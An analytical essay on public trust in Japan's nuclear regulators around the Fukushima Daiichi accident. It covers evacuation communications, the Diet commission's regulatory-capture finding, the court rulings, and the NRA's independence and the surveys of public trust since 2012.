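
### Trust before the accident

There is little evidence of public trust from before March 2011, so it is hard to tell how much the accident destroyed. According to Vivoda and Graetz, opposition to nuclear power rose after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a series of Japanese accidents in the 1990s, but each time opinion soon returned to general ambivalence. The government and the industry responded to opposition with expensive publicity campaigns instead of changing policy.

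In Japan, as in the United States, opinion on nuclear power is a poor measure of trust in the regulator. Trade journalists at NS Energy thought the damage the 2002 scandal did to public confidence could "hardly be exaggerated", but this was their own judgment rather than a poll result, and reactors kept running. The scandal drew about 180 people to a public forum in Tokyo that November to discuss whether they were getting the information they wanted, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *「市民参加懇談会ｉｎ東京」（第２回）の概要* (2002).

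Nakagawa surveyed people about the new regulator in 2014, and most did not trust it. She began asking after the accident, so her figures can't measure how far trust had fallen. The public may have had little trust in the old regulator either.

### What residents heard in March 2011

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, and the tsunami reached the plant about 50 minutes later. The National Diet of Japan's commission compared the official orders with the state of the reactors. The times when fuel damage began come from TEPCO's later analysis.

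| Time | State of the plant | Official order |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, about 6:50 p.m. | Core damage begins in Unit 1 | None yet for residents |
| March 11, 9:23 p.m. | | Evacuate within 3 km |
| March 12, 5:44 a.m. | | Evacuate within 10 km |
| March 12, 3:36 p.m. | The Unit 1 building explodes | Evacuate within 20 km, later the same day |
| March 13–14 | Core damage begins in Units 3 and 2, and the Unit 3 building explodes | |
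| March 15 | Unit 2 releases a large amount of radioactivity | Stay indoors between 20 and 30 km |

Fukushima Prefecture ordered an evacuation within two kilometers of the plant half an hour before the national government issued its first evacuation order, because neither government knew what the other was doing. The order to stay indoors dragged on while residents ran short of supplies, and the national government eventually advised them to leave voluntarily instead. Some evacuees had to move several times. Others unknowingly went to places with high radiation, where they received no further orders until April.

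TEPCO did not acknowledge until May that fuel in the reactors had melted, although by its own analysis the damage in Unit 1 had begun about four hours after the earthquake. Some caution was reasonable because engineers could not look inside the reactors, but it was not the whole reason for the delay. In 2016 TEPCO admitted that its president had ordered staff during the accident not to use the word "meltdown". Suzuki notes in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* that the wording TEPCO and NISA used about the state of the cores fed public anxiety and distrust.

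NISA also directly withheld information from the public. On the morning of March 14, pressure was rising in Unit 3's reactor vessel, and TEPCO recorded that it had not announced this because NISA had forbidden it to. The prime minister's office had asked only to be told what TEPCO was going to announce. That night TEPCO issued a press release about pumping seawater into Unit 2, but did not mention that radiation at the plant's entrance had risen a few hours earlier.

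Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, repeatedly said that the radiation would have no immediate effect on health. Suzuki considers the statement accurate but says it failed to calm people, while the Diet commission thought it gave them a false sense of security. Both may be right, since the statement ruled out radiation sickness while parents near the plant were asking about the risk of cancer years later and whether to take their children away from the area.

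### The SPEEDI forecasts

The government had a computer system, SPEEDI, for predicting where radioactivity from an accident would travel. A second system was supposed to collect data from the reactor and tell SPEEDI how much radioactivity was being released. That system failed, and without its data SPEEDI could not estimate doses reliably. Suzuki reports that the first private inquiry into the accident, in 2012, concluded, as the Diet commission did, that officials could not have used SPEEDI to set evacuation zones.

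On March 23 the Nuclear Safety Commission published an estimate of the plume, calculated backwards from radiation measurements. Many people thought this was a forecast that the government had held since the first days and kept secret. The Diet commission called that a misunderstanding and said it had deepened public distrust.

People were wrong about that map, but the government had withheld other forecasts. Staff had been running SPEEDI since March 11 with an assumed release rate, and officials did not publish most of the results until late April or May. Such forecasts can show which way the wind will carry a plume, though not how large a dose to expect, and that could have helped families choose a road out of town. Officials who feared that people would read too much into the maps could have published them with a warning.

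Measurements could have replaced the forecasts, but only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed monitoring posts was still working. An explosion at the plant prevented an early military flight, and the science ministry did not measure radiation from the air beyond 30 kilometers until March 25, according to the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. The March 23 map showed high radiation in some areas within 30 kilometers, but the government took about a month to evacuate them.

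### When residents found out

The Diet commission sent a questionnaire to 21,000 of the 55,000 households in the evacuated towns and villages, and 10,633 replied, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima evacuees failed by information flow*. Angry people may have been more likely to reply, and respondents were recalling events from months before. But their accounts fit the official timeline, and with so many replies, the main pattern is unlikely to be due to who chose to respond.

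Only about 20 percent of residents in the town that hosted the plant knew of the accident when the government ordered the first evacuation. Most people within 10 kilometers learned of it when the government ordered them to evacuate at 5:44 the next morning, more than 12 hours after TEPCO had formally notified it of an emergency. The order did not explain what had happened. Many people expected to be away for only a few days and took almost nothing with them. Hospitals and nursing homes struggled to find transport, and 60 patients died that month from complications of the evacuation.

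The government's investigators also collected the questions that evacuees most wanted answered, including why the government and TEPCO had made announcements late and then changed what they said.

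## The Diet commission's finding that the regulator had been captured

The government investigators who collected those questions answered to the cabinet, whose handling of the accident was part of their inquiry. Prime Minister Naoto Kan's government appointed them in May 2011 under Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer known for studying why technical projects fail. They had no legal power to demand testimony or documents. A private foundation, the Rebuild Japan Initiative, organized a second inquiry, but TEPCO's top managers declined to give it interviews.

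On October 30, 2011, a law created a commission outside the ministries that could request documents and, if an agency refused, ask the Diet to use its own investigative powers. It was the first independent commission chartered by the National Diet of Japan. The Diet's leaders told the members to work without bias for or against nuclear power and to put people's safety ahead of the structural safety of reactors. The members did not study whether Japan should keep nuclear power or restart its idle reactors.

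### Ten members and an open inquiry

The presiding officers of the two houses appointed the commission's members on December 8, 2011, and received their report on July 5, 2012. The chairman was Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The others were a seismologist, a chemist, a radiation doctor, two lawyers, a former ambassador, a science journalist, a designer of social systems and Reiko Hachisuka, who chaired the society of commerce in Okuma, a town that hosted the plant. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* lists her as the local resident. She told the first meeting that TEPCO and the government had said for years that the plant was safe, and that she now lived in temporary housing.

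Some members of the Diet commission had criticized nuclear safety long before the accident. The seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi had warned since 1997 that an earthquake could set off a reactor disaster. Russell Peterson had complained in 1979 that the Kemeny Commission never asked qualified critics to check its work. The Diet avoided that fault by appointing critics, but this also gave defenders of the industry a reason to question the commission's neutrality.

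The commissioners and their staff spent more than 900 hours on hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, visited nuclear plants nine times, and sent three teams abroad. All 19 commission meetings were open to the public, and the commission broadcast all but the first online, in Japanese and English, to a total of 800,000 viewers. More than 400 evacuees came to three town meetings, and one from Okuma said of the years of assurances, "We had been brainwashed." People also sent more than 170,000 comments through social media.

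The public could watch the Diet commission's hearings online, including its questioning of Kan, TEPCO's chairman and the former head of NISA. Only months earlier, the public had learned that NISA had asked utilities to plant speakers at its own meetings. At one hearing, Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, admitted that its safety guidelines were defective and apologized. The guideline for choosing reactor sites dated from 1964.

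### What evacuees and workers wrote

In the evacuee survey, which ran from March 15 to April 11, 2012, fewer than 15 percent of residents said they had received evacuation training for a nuclear disaster before the accident, and fewer than 10 percent said anyone had explained that an accident was possible. About 70 percent of residents of the five towns nearest the two Fukushima plants moved four times or more in the year after the accident. About half of Namie's residents first fled to places where radiation turned out to be high.

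Of the 10,633 people who replied, 8,073 added comments. A former contract worker from Okuma recalled asking a team leader what would happen if a tsunami like Sumatra's hit Japan. The team leader answered, "Impossible!" When the commission's staff sorted the comments by topic, the most common was a demand for a thorough investigation with full disclosure, with 1,120 mentions. Another 909 called the government's information and behavior unreliable, and 628 said the same of TEPCO.

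Residents near Three Mile Island rated the utility far below the regulator. The Japanese comments suggest less trust in the regulator than in the utility, but they are only a rough measure because the commission did not ask people to compare the two, and many commenters were probably thinking of the cabinet rather than NISA.

The commission also wrote to about 5,500 people who were working at the plant on March 11, and 2,415 answered. About 40 percent of TEPCO's employees said they had received a warning that the reactors were or might become dangerous, but hardly any of the subcontractors' workers had. Around 30 percent of workers were never told their total radiation dose. Some subcontractors refused to take part or supplied the wrong addresses, so the commissioners considered only the answers from TEPCO's own staff statistically reliable.

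### The argument for capture

The National Diet of Japan's commissioners used "regulatory capture" to mean that oversight of an industry "effectively ceases". Their argument begins with the claim that NISA knew less than the companies it regulated, and it does not depend on bribery.

TEPCO employed the engineers who understood its reactors, while Japanese officials typically moved between posts within a ministry. After hearing testimony from former NRC chairman Richard Meserve in February 2012, the commissioners noted that most NRC employees spend their entire careers on nuclear safety. A regulator without such specialists has to rely on outside expertise. NISA judged tsunami risk by a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which it adopted without checking whether it was valid. The commission considered the power companies' involvement in the society's choice of that method improper.

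Units 1 to 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were designed in the 1960s for shaking of 265 gal, or about 0.27 times the acceleration of gravity. The Nuclear Safety Commission issued stricter guidelines in 2006, and NISA told utilities to check existing plants against them, a review known as a "backcheck". In March 2008 TEPCO reported that Unit 5 met the new guidelines at 600 gal. Its report covered the reactor building and only seven of the many other important items, but NISA accepted it. The full backcheck was due in June 2009. TEPCO decided on its own to postpone it to January 2016, and NISA allowed the delay. When the earthquake came, the company had added none of the required reinforcements to Units 1 to 3.

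The commission made a similar case about tsunamis. From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. NISA published nothing about its evaluations and kept no records of them. TEPCO cited a biased probability calculation to argue that a large tsunami was unlikely, yet it also argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to base a safety assessment on, which gave it a reason to wait.

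The commission's strongest evidence concerns station blackout, the loss of AC power from both the grid and the plant's own generators. Regulators had long assumed that a blackout would be short. After a plant in Taiwan suffered one, a NISA official assured the Nuclear Safety Commission that power cuts on the Japanese grid usually lasted about 30 minutes and that reactors of the Fukushima type could withstand a blackout for at least eight hours. On March 11, damage to Unit 1's core began about three hours after the tsunami, which had also knocked out the reactor's batteries.

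According to the commission, NISA told the operators that they did not need to plan for a blackout, because it was improbable and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write the report justifying this. NISA failed to answer several requests for information about the episode, and the commissioners got the information only by invoking the Diet's legal right to demand it.

Since the early 1990s, regulators had left precautions against severe accidents to the operators' discretion. When they began to favor binding rules around 2010, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' lobbying body, pressed them to slow down. When Tsunehisa Katsumata, TEPCO's chairman and a former head of the federation, testified in May 2012, the commissioners learned how the federation had served as a forum for lobbying.

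| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| NISA knew less than the operators | Public testimony by the heads of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission |
| NISA let earthquake work slide | TEPCO's interim backcheck reports of 2008 and 2009, its changed deadline, and later analyses in which TEPCO and NISA found substandard pipe supports in Unit 5 |
| NISA let tsunami work slide | Warnings that NISA and TEPCO had shared since 2006, though NISA kept no records |
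| NISA excused operators from planning for blackouts | Information that NISA surrendered under the Diet's legal powers |
| The utilities weakened new rules | Katsumata's testimony and the history of talks on earthquake guidelines and severe accidents |

Foreign readers could not easily check these steps. The English summary names few of the underlying documents. According to a notice in it, the summary contains selected elements of the Japanese report, which prevails if the two differ.

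### How well the finding holds

A regulator's request that companies write its excuse for not regulating them is hard to explain innocently. But regulators also had their own motives for resisting tougher rules. The state had argued in lawsuits over reactor licenses that the existing rules ensured safety. When officials discussed severe accidents in the early 1990s, some worried that compulsory measures would be an admission that those rules were deficient. Others saw no need for action because the calculated risk was about 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, compared with an international target of 1 in 10,000 for existing plants. Yet Japanese planning for severe accidents covered only causes inside the plant, such as human error, and left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

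Officials who thought this way would have resisted new rules even without lobbying. The commissioners partly recognized this when they wrote that regulators and operators shared an interest in keeping reactors running and avoiding lawsuits, which describes a partnership as much as capture. Kazuo Matsunaga, for example, had led NISA in 2004 and 2005 and was METI's top civil servant at the time of the accident. He could have favored the industry out of loyalty to his ministry's policy, without any pressure from TEPCO.

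The commissioners also described TEPCO as obedient to METI and adept at weakening the ministry's regulations. Both can be true if the company followed the ministry on energy policy but usually got its way on safety.

The claim that oversight had effectively ceased goes too far. NISA's backcheck prompted TEPCO's 2008 estimate of a 15.7-meter tsunami. Okuyama reports that the company's civil engineers concluded that the plant needed stronger defenses to comply with the rules. On July 31, 2008, Sakae Muto, the second-ranking manager of the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for more research. Toshiaki Sakai, who managed the engineers' group, saw this as "buying time". In 2009 the company also rejected the engineers' proposal for a team from different sections to work on tsunami defenses.

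TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-meter figure only on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. NISA could impose a requirement that TEPCO's engineers took seriously, but it did not learn the results of their calculations until then. This is good evidence for the first step in the commission's argument, that NISA depended on the operator for knowledge. It is less clear evidence that the industry controlled the agency, since a merely weak or badly staffed regulator could have failed in the same way.

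The commission did not uncover the details of the 2008 decision, which prosecutors collected in 2012 and 2013. Muto testified publicly before the commission in March 2012. According to its short note of the hearing, he claimed he was unaware of studies pointing to a large tsunami. That is hard to reconcile with the later evidence about the July meeting, although the note may oversimplify what he said. The commissioners could check his answers only against documents they knew to request.

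### Four inquiries, four emphases

| Inquiry | Published | Method | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | February 2012 | Voluntary interviews | Private companies carried out national policy, so they could say they had met the government's standards |
| TEPCO | June 2012 | Internal investigation | Staff could not have imagined such an earthquake and tsunami |
| Diet | July 2012 | Interviews and some public hearings, backed by legal powers | Collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO |
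| Government | July 2012 | Mostly closed interviews, without legal powers | Among other causes, TEPCO's compartmentalized organization and poor sharing of information |

The private investigators concentrated on how Japan had prepared for, tried to prevent and responded to the accident, according to International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a follow-up report. Their explanation overlaps with the Diet's, because a company that can cite the government's standards has little reason to exceed them. The government's investigators also examined tsunami science, severe accidents and the regulator's organization, so the inquiries differed more in how harshly they judged these subjects than in which subjects they covered.

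TEPCO's account was the outlier, and the company later revised it. Takafumi Anegawa, an engineer who returned to the nuclear division after the accident, thought TEPCO could never run a reactor again if that account was the extent of its remorse. His group wrote a supplementary report, which TEPCO published in March 2013 over fierce opposition from the public affairs and planning departments, who argued that admitting a man-made element would betray former managers who might face lawsuits. Okuyama notes that the company still left out the engineers' rejected proposals.

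The inquiries disagreed most sharply about the earthquake. The Diet commission thought shaking might have cracked a pipe in Unit 1 and caused a small leak before the tsunami arrived. It also argued that one of the unit's emergency power supplies may have failed before the water reached it, because TEPCO's reported arrival time was when a gauge 1.5 kilometers offshore detected the waves, and they reached the plant later. The government's investigators, TEPCO and NISA all blamed flooding for the loss of power. The NRA also blamed the tsunami after studying the question in 2014. The commission acknowledged its uncertainty and asked for further examination by a third party, but its leading technical suspicion has not held up well.

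One advantage of the government's closed interviews was that witnesses could speak more frankly. Masao Yoshida, who managed the plant during the accident and had headed the department that oversaw the tsunami work in 2008, told the investigators that "academics can say it's possible as much as they like", but that this was no basis for proper design. TEPCO's chairman was much more guarded on camera before the Diet commission. INPO's defenders also argue that people are franker in confidential evaluations. However, the public could not read Yoshida's testimony until 2014.

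### The dispute over "Made in Japan"

Kurokawa's opening message in the English summary called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He traced its fundamental causes to conventions of Japanese culture such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same.

Much of the foreign coverage centered on this message. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (2012) reported that the commission had blamed no single organization "but rather Japanese culture itself". That is a poor summary of a report that accuses NISA and TEPCO of negligence by name, but Kurokawa's message had encouraged this reading. Scientific American called the message "curiously abstract".

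The Japanese digest, which the Japan Atomic Energy Commission circulated at one of its meetings, opens differently. In it, the commissioners traced regulatory capture to the years of rapid economic growth, when politicians, officials and business leaders pursued nuclear power as a national goal. They also blamed almost fifty years of one-party rule, and careers in which people joined an organization straight from university and rose by seniority. The digest mentions a national mindset too, but gives more weight to institutions, which a parliament can change.

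The Japanese energy-policy site GEPR (2012) pointed out that Japanese borrowed the economic term "regulatory capture" from English. Its critic searched the full report's section on capture, found nothing in the account of lobbying that justified the label "Made in Japan", and added that lobbying is much more intense in the United States. A more general objection is that a cultural explanation spreads the blame over 128 million people and puts too little on the few who made the decisions. Kurokawa denied that he wanted to lay blame. He wanted to prevent a repeat of the accident, and the commission thought that replacing individuals would not achieve that.

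The critics' argument is stronger. TEPCO's civil engineers, who were also Japanese, proposed countermeasures that their managers refused. Another Japanese utility, Tohoku Electric, had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 meters above the sea, and the plant survived although it was closer to the earthquake's epicenter. The Kemeny Commission also found a complacent "mindset" and an ignored written warning in the United States, where nobody blamed national culture. Deference may have made it harder for the engineers to insist, but it can't explain why managers at one Japanese company chose differently from managers at another.

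### What the courts decided

The commissioners wrote that the accident "could and should have been foreseen". Judges had to answer narrower questions, and the rulings went both ways.

Evacuees who sued the state relied on Ordinance 62, which set technical standards for nuclear plants. In 2006 it required protective measures wherever an expected tsunami could endanger a reactor, according to the text reproduced by MEXT (2026), the education and science ministry. In July 2002 a government earthquake research body forecast that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. The plaintiffs argued that METI should have used its powers to make TEPCO act on the forecast.

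The Sendai High Court agreed in September 2020 and held the state liable along with TEPCO. On March 2, 2022, the Supreme Court refused to hear TEPCO's appeal, so the company owed evacuees more than the official compensation guidelines provided, including damages for the loss of their hometowns. But on June 17 the court ruled for the state by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that TEPCO would have built a sea wall to match the forecast, and that the real tsunami was so much larger that it would have flooded the plant anyway. They did not decide whether officials should have foreseen the danger. The dissenting justice, Mamoru Miura, thought TEPCO could also have made its buildings watertight. A legal scholar also criticized the majority's ruling in a Japanese law journal in September 2022.

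Three former TEPCO executives, Katsumata, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, faced criminal charges over the deaths of hospital patients during the evacuation. Prosecutors had declined to bring the case, but a citizens' review panel forced an indictment. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019 because the judges did not consider the 2002 forecast reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court confirmed the other two acquittals in March 2025.

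Shareholders who sued TEPCO's former executives won at first. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Muto, Takekuro and Masataka Shimizu, TEPCO's president during the accident, to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The judges found that the executives could have foreseen the tsunami and that watertight doors could have prevented the disaster. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order, finding that the executives did not have enough grounds to foresee such a tsunami. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

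These rulings weaken the commission's claim that the accident was foreseeable and preventable, but they do not show that NISA supervised TEPCO properly. A criminal court must be sure that a particular person could have foreseen a particular danger, and the Supreme Court's ruling for the state depended on how high a hypothetical seawall would have been. The commissioners still have the stronger case on the question they asked, which was whether a competent regulator would have waited nine years for more certainty about a forecast from the government's own experts.

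### What parliament did with the report

The commissioners made seven recommendations and asked the Diet to debate them thoroughly. But the Diet had passed the law creating the new regulator, the NRA, on June 20, 2012, two weeks before it received the report, so the commission's final criteria for a regulator came too late to shape the NRA. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda had also already restarted a reactor at the Ohi plant at the beginning of July, citing the energy supply.

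Three of the recommendations called for action by the Diet itself:

- **A permanent committee to supervise the regulator**, with independent expert advisers. The House of Representatives set up a special committee on nuclear issues in 2013 and gave it an advisory board, which included Kurokawa, in 2017. This is the nearest the Diet came to following the advice, but a special committee lacks the standing of a permanent one.
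- **A monitoring body for the utilities**, appointed by the Diet and entitled to inspect their sites. Ten years after the report, the Diet had not created one.
- **A system of independent commissions** for unresolved questions such as the decommissioning of reactors. The Diet had not created this either, although the commission itself had shown how much its legal powers could extract from an unwilling agency.

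The Diet added a clause to its own governing law requiring the cabinet to report every year on what it had done in response to the commission. In its summary for fiscal 2020, the cabinet notes that the first and seventh recommendations and part of the fourth are matters for the Diet, and it starts its account of progress with the second. The clause does not require the Diet to report on its own share.

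## Japan's new regulator since 2012 and how the public sees it

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) began work on September 19, 2012, when all but two of Japan's reactors stood idle. The Diet commission wanted a regulator that was independent, open about its decisions, expert, in sole control during an emergency and willing to revise its own rules. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021) recounts these criteria and reports real improvement on several of them, but no recovery of public trust.

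### Protection against capture

Lawmakers placed the NRA under the Ministry of the Environment and gave it the work of both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The founding act's stated purpose includes ending the harm caused by dividing nuclear policy among ministries (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012). The NRA is an "Article 3" body, like Japan's antimonopoly watchdog. The Monkey Cage's *Post-Fukushima Nuclear Politics in Japan, Part 2* (2013) explains that such a body exercises its powers without supervision from a minister. The NRA's offices were also in Roppongi, away from nearly all the ministries.

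The prime minister appoints the five commissioners for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. He can remove them only on narrow grounds, such as incapacity or misconduct, and the law bars people who work for nuclear operators from serving. However, Yurman's *Japan launches nuclear safety agency* (2012) reported that the first commissioners started work without the Diet's approval. They received it only in February 2013. FoE Japan's *Q&A これでいいの?原子力規制委員会* (2012) noted that lawyers, citizens and members of the Diet thought some of the choices broke the ban on industry figures. The chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, had been vice chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which helped to set nuclear policy.

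The act's "no-return rule" forbids NRA staff to return to ministries that promote nuclear power. An official who expects to go back to the industry ministry has a reason not to annoy it. The act allowed unavoidable exceptions for the first five years because the NRA needed people who understood reactors, and most of them already worked for the government. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation considers these exceptions a loophole. It also notes that the environment minister controls the secretariat's budget and appointments, while the heads of the French and American regulators allocate their own.

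To be independent in practice, the NRA had to be able to check a utility's calculations. Before the accident, a technical body that supported NISA had copied inspection checklists from drafts by the utilities. The NRA absorbed that body in 2014 and sent staff to train at the US regulator. Reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still found serious gaps in 2016. The Express Tribune reported that they made 26 recommendations and suggestions and noted two examples of good practice. Japan was then revising its law to allow unannounced inspections. When the reviewers returned in January 2020, they credited the NRA with better training. A senior TEPCO official told the foundation that inspectors could now look at equipment and identify what sort of accident might happen there. This is one anonymous opinion, but the official had little to gain from praising the people who inspect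 his company.

### Open meetings and a gap in the rule

Before the NRA existed, officials treated openness as a way to win trust. A July 2012 Cabinet Secretariat note named transparency as one of three principles a trusted regulator would need, and the agenda for the future commissioners' preparatory meeting included "regaining the people's trust."

On its first day, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) adopted a transparency policy. It would publish documents without waiting for a request, unless the information law exempted them. It would also open its meetings on regulation to the public, keep records of its discussions with companies, and give orders and legal interpretations in writing. Commissioners may not meet a utility alone, and staff must film any meeting between commissioners and a utility that lasts five minutes or more. The NRA held 141 press conferences in the year to March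 2014, according to Nakagawa.

This was a large change from NISA, which had planted speakers at public meetings and kept no records of its tsunami evaluations. A resident of a plant town could now watch an official question a utility's engineers, and outside experts and journalists could look for questions the official had missed.

The disclosure policy covered regulated companies but not the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In December 2022 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an antinuclear group, revealed that NRA staff had been holding private talks with the ministry's energy agency about rules for aging reactors. The commissioners discussed the matter within days. On January 25, 2023, the secretariat proposed extending the disclosure rules to meetings with every body covered by the no-return rule, and the commissioners amended the policy that day.

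The NRA's quick correction counts in its favor, and publishing an agenda and a summary afterward takes little work. But for ten years the rule had not covered the relationship that most worried the Diet commission, and outsiders discovered the talks.

### Deadlines, refusals and a ban

The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013 and applied to existing plants as well as new ones. By late 2019, only 8 of the 48 gigawatts of nuclear capacity that Japan had before the accident were running, according to *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020). Slow reviews are weak evidence that the NRA is strict, because a utility can also slow a review by submitting poor documents. The NRA's conduct in individual disputes is better evidence.

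The NRA required each plant to build a backup facility from which staff could control the reactor if terrorists seized or destroyed the main control room. It set a deadline of July 2018, but relented in January 2016 and allowed each plant five years from the approval of its construction plan. In 2019 several utilities asked for still more time, and the commissioners refused. Kyushu Electric had to shut the two reactors at its Sendai plant, the first to restart under the new rules, in March and May 2020. Kansai Electric shut a reactor at Takahama that October. By contrast, the NRA's predecessor, NISA, had let TEPCO put off its earthquake review by more than six years.

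The NRA went further at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast, where in November 2024 it rejected an application for the first time under its 2013 standards. Its rules forbid building important safety equipment above a fault that may have moved in roughly the last 120,000 years, so Japan Atomic Power had to show that no such fault ran beneath its Unit 2 reactor. During the review, NRA staff noticed that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its submission. The commissioners suspended the review twice and eventually let the company submit a corrected application. They rejected it, nine years after the original application, because they could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

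In the Tsuruga case, the company carried the burden of proof, so the commissioners could refuse without proving that the fault was active. Before 2011, the opposite arrangement had let TEPCO treat doubts about the tsunami forecast as a reason to wait. The Tsuruga refusal is strong evidence that the industry has not captured the NRA, because it left the company with only one reactor it could hope to run. But the NRA can still miss false submissions, as it did when its reviewers accepted falsified earthquake data from the Hamaoka plant.

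The NRA's record at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's huge plant in Niigata Prefecture, is more mixed. Two of the plant's reactors passed the NRA's safety review in December 2017. In September 2020 an employee entered the central control room using a colleague's identity card, and inspectors later learned that intrusion detectors around the site had been broken for months without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which kept it from starting any reactor there. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023, after more than two and a half years of additional inspections.

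But the NRA's own secretariat had learned of the misused card within days and did not tell the commissioners until January 2021. In the meantime, the commissioners endorsed TEPCO's fitness to run the plant. Outsiders could not have noticed the omission, because security incidents are among the few things the NRA's transparency policy lets it keep secret. The commissioners' meetings were filmed, but this did not help because the commissioners had not been told about the incident.

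### The vote on reactor lifetimes

After the accident, lawmakers limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years. The NRA granted the first extensions, to two reactors, in June 2016 over critics' objections (South China Morning Post, *Safety warnings persist over Japan's renewed nuclear power play*, 2016). In 2022 the government decided not to count the years a reactor had spent shut down for reviews or court orders toward the limit.

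A hypothetical reactor that started in 1985 and stood idle from 2011 to 2024 would have reached its 60-year limit in 2045. Under the new method it could run until 2058, when it would be 73 years old. Idle reactors avoid some kinds of wear, such as radiation damage to the steel vessel, but their concrete and cables still age.

On February 13, 2023, the commissioners voted four to one for a matching change in their own rules. They would check a reactor's aging at least every ten years once it had run for 30. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who led the Tsuruga review, voted against the change. He objected that no new scientific finding justified it and that it did not make reactors safer. He also pointed out that the longer the NRA took over a careful review, the older the reactor could be when it closed. Tomoyuki Sugiyama voted in favor but complained that an outside deadline had rushed the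 discussion.

The majority had a reasonable case. The commissioners had said in 2020 that how long a reactor may run was a question of energy policy, and repeated inspections may be a better guide to an old plant's condition than a fixed limit. But a regulator that leaves the limit to the industry ministry has to be stricter about inspections, and the private talks made it harder for the public to believe the NRA had reached its view independently. The open vote at least showed the public that the commissioners disagreed, which NISA had never allowed.

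### Independent, compliant or too strict

In *Nuclear Restart Politics*, the political scientist Koppenborg (2021) makes the best-developed case that the NRA resisted capture. The Liberal Democratic Party returned to power in 2012 intending to restart reactors quickly, yet only six were operating in 2020. Koppenborg argues that the "nuclear village", the alliance of the ruling party, the industry ministry and the utilities, kept control of policy goals but lost control of carrying them out, mainly because of the NRA and a large increase in citizens' lawsuits. *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, her summary of the book, adds that independent regulation raised the utilities' safety costs.

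Her distinction fits the record well. The NRA's decisions to deny utilities extra time and refuse a license concerned how a policy works in practice. When the government changed the policy's goal by lengthening reactor lifetimes, the NRA adapted. *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority*, a conference paper, credits the agency's independence to its in-house expertise and its distance from the rest of the bureaucracy. The talks of 2022 suggest that this distance had shrunk. Hiroshi Katayama, the NRA's top official from July 2022, had come from the industry ministry.

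Industry supporters complain that the NRA is unpredictable and too strict. *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* traces the agency's style largely to the personality of its chairman, Tanaka. But the Tsuruga refusal came seven years after he left in 2017, so the law and the staff must account for some of the strictness.

Critics also objected that the NRA lacked democratic oversight. FoE Japan noted in 2012 that the power to license or stop a reactor had moved from the industry minister, whom voters could in theory remove, to commissioners whom they could not. Tanaka had let the Ohi plant keep running on the grounds that he did not deal with political matters, and FoE Japan criticized him for this. In June 2013 Takuya Hattori of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's association, made a similar complaint. He wrote that Niigata Prefecture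 and the city of Tsuruga had asked the NRA's chairman for an explanation and received none, and he contrasted this with the American regulator, which Congress oversees. Both critics had a point, since the Diet had no permanent committee to supervise the NRA.

### What the surveys measured

| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poortinga and Aoyagi, Japan | 959 in January 2007 and 1,399 in July 2011, face to face | "Current rules and regulations are sufficient to control nuclear power" | Agreed: 19%, then 9% |
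| Poortinga and Aoyagi, Britain | 1,491 in 2005 and 1,822 in 2010, face to face | Confident that the government "adequately regulates nuclear power" | Agreed: 32%, then 41% |
| Shinoda and colleagues | 500 within 30 km of Tokyo Station in each January, 2011 to 2013 | Do you feel safe or anxious about nuclear power? | Anxious or somewhat anxious: 50%, then 71%, then 74% |
| Nakagawa | 1,500 in Aomori, Fukushima and Tokyo, September 2014 | Can you leave nuclear safety decisions to "any specific administrative body"? | Disagreed or moderately disagreed: 85% |
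| Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization | 1,200 nationwide, October 2020 | Is it possible to secure the safety of nuclear plants in the future? | Yes 21%, no 30% |

The British and Japanese figures come from Poortinga and Aoyagi (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*. The fall in Japan is much too large to be sampling error. Poortinga and Aoyagi wrote that the Japanese public appeared to have lost trust completely, but trust was already low before the accident. In 2007, four years earlier, fewer than one in five people thought the rules sufficient, and this matters more for the history of trust than the later fall.

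The comparison with Britain is weaker because pollsters asked about the government there and about the rules in Japan. Both British surveys also took place before the accident, so the rise from 32 to 41 percent does not measure how Britons reacted to it. In August 2011, in response to a different question, 31 percent of British respondents were confident the country could handle a major nuclear accident. The Japanese survey of July 2011 is a baseline for the NRA because it measured opinion of the system the NRA replaced. A later survey with the same wording would show whether the new agency made a difference, but Poortinga and Aoyagi's series ends with the July 2011 survey.

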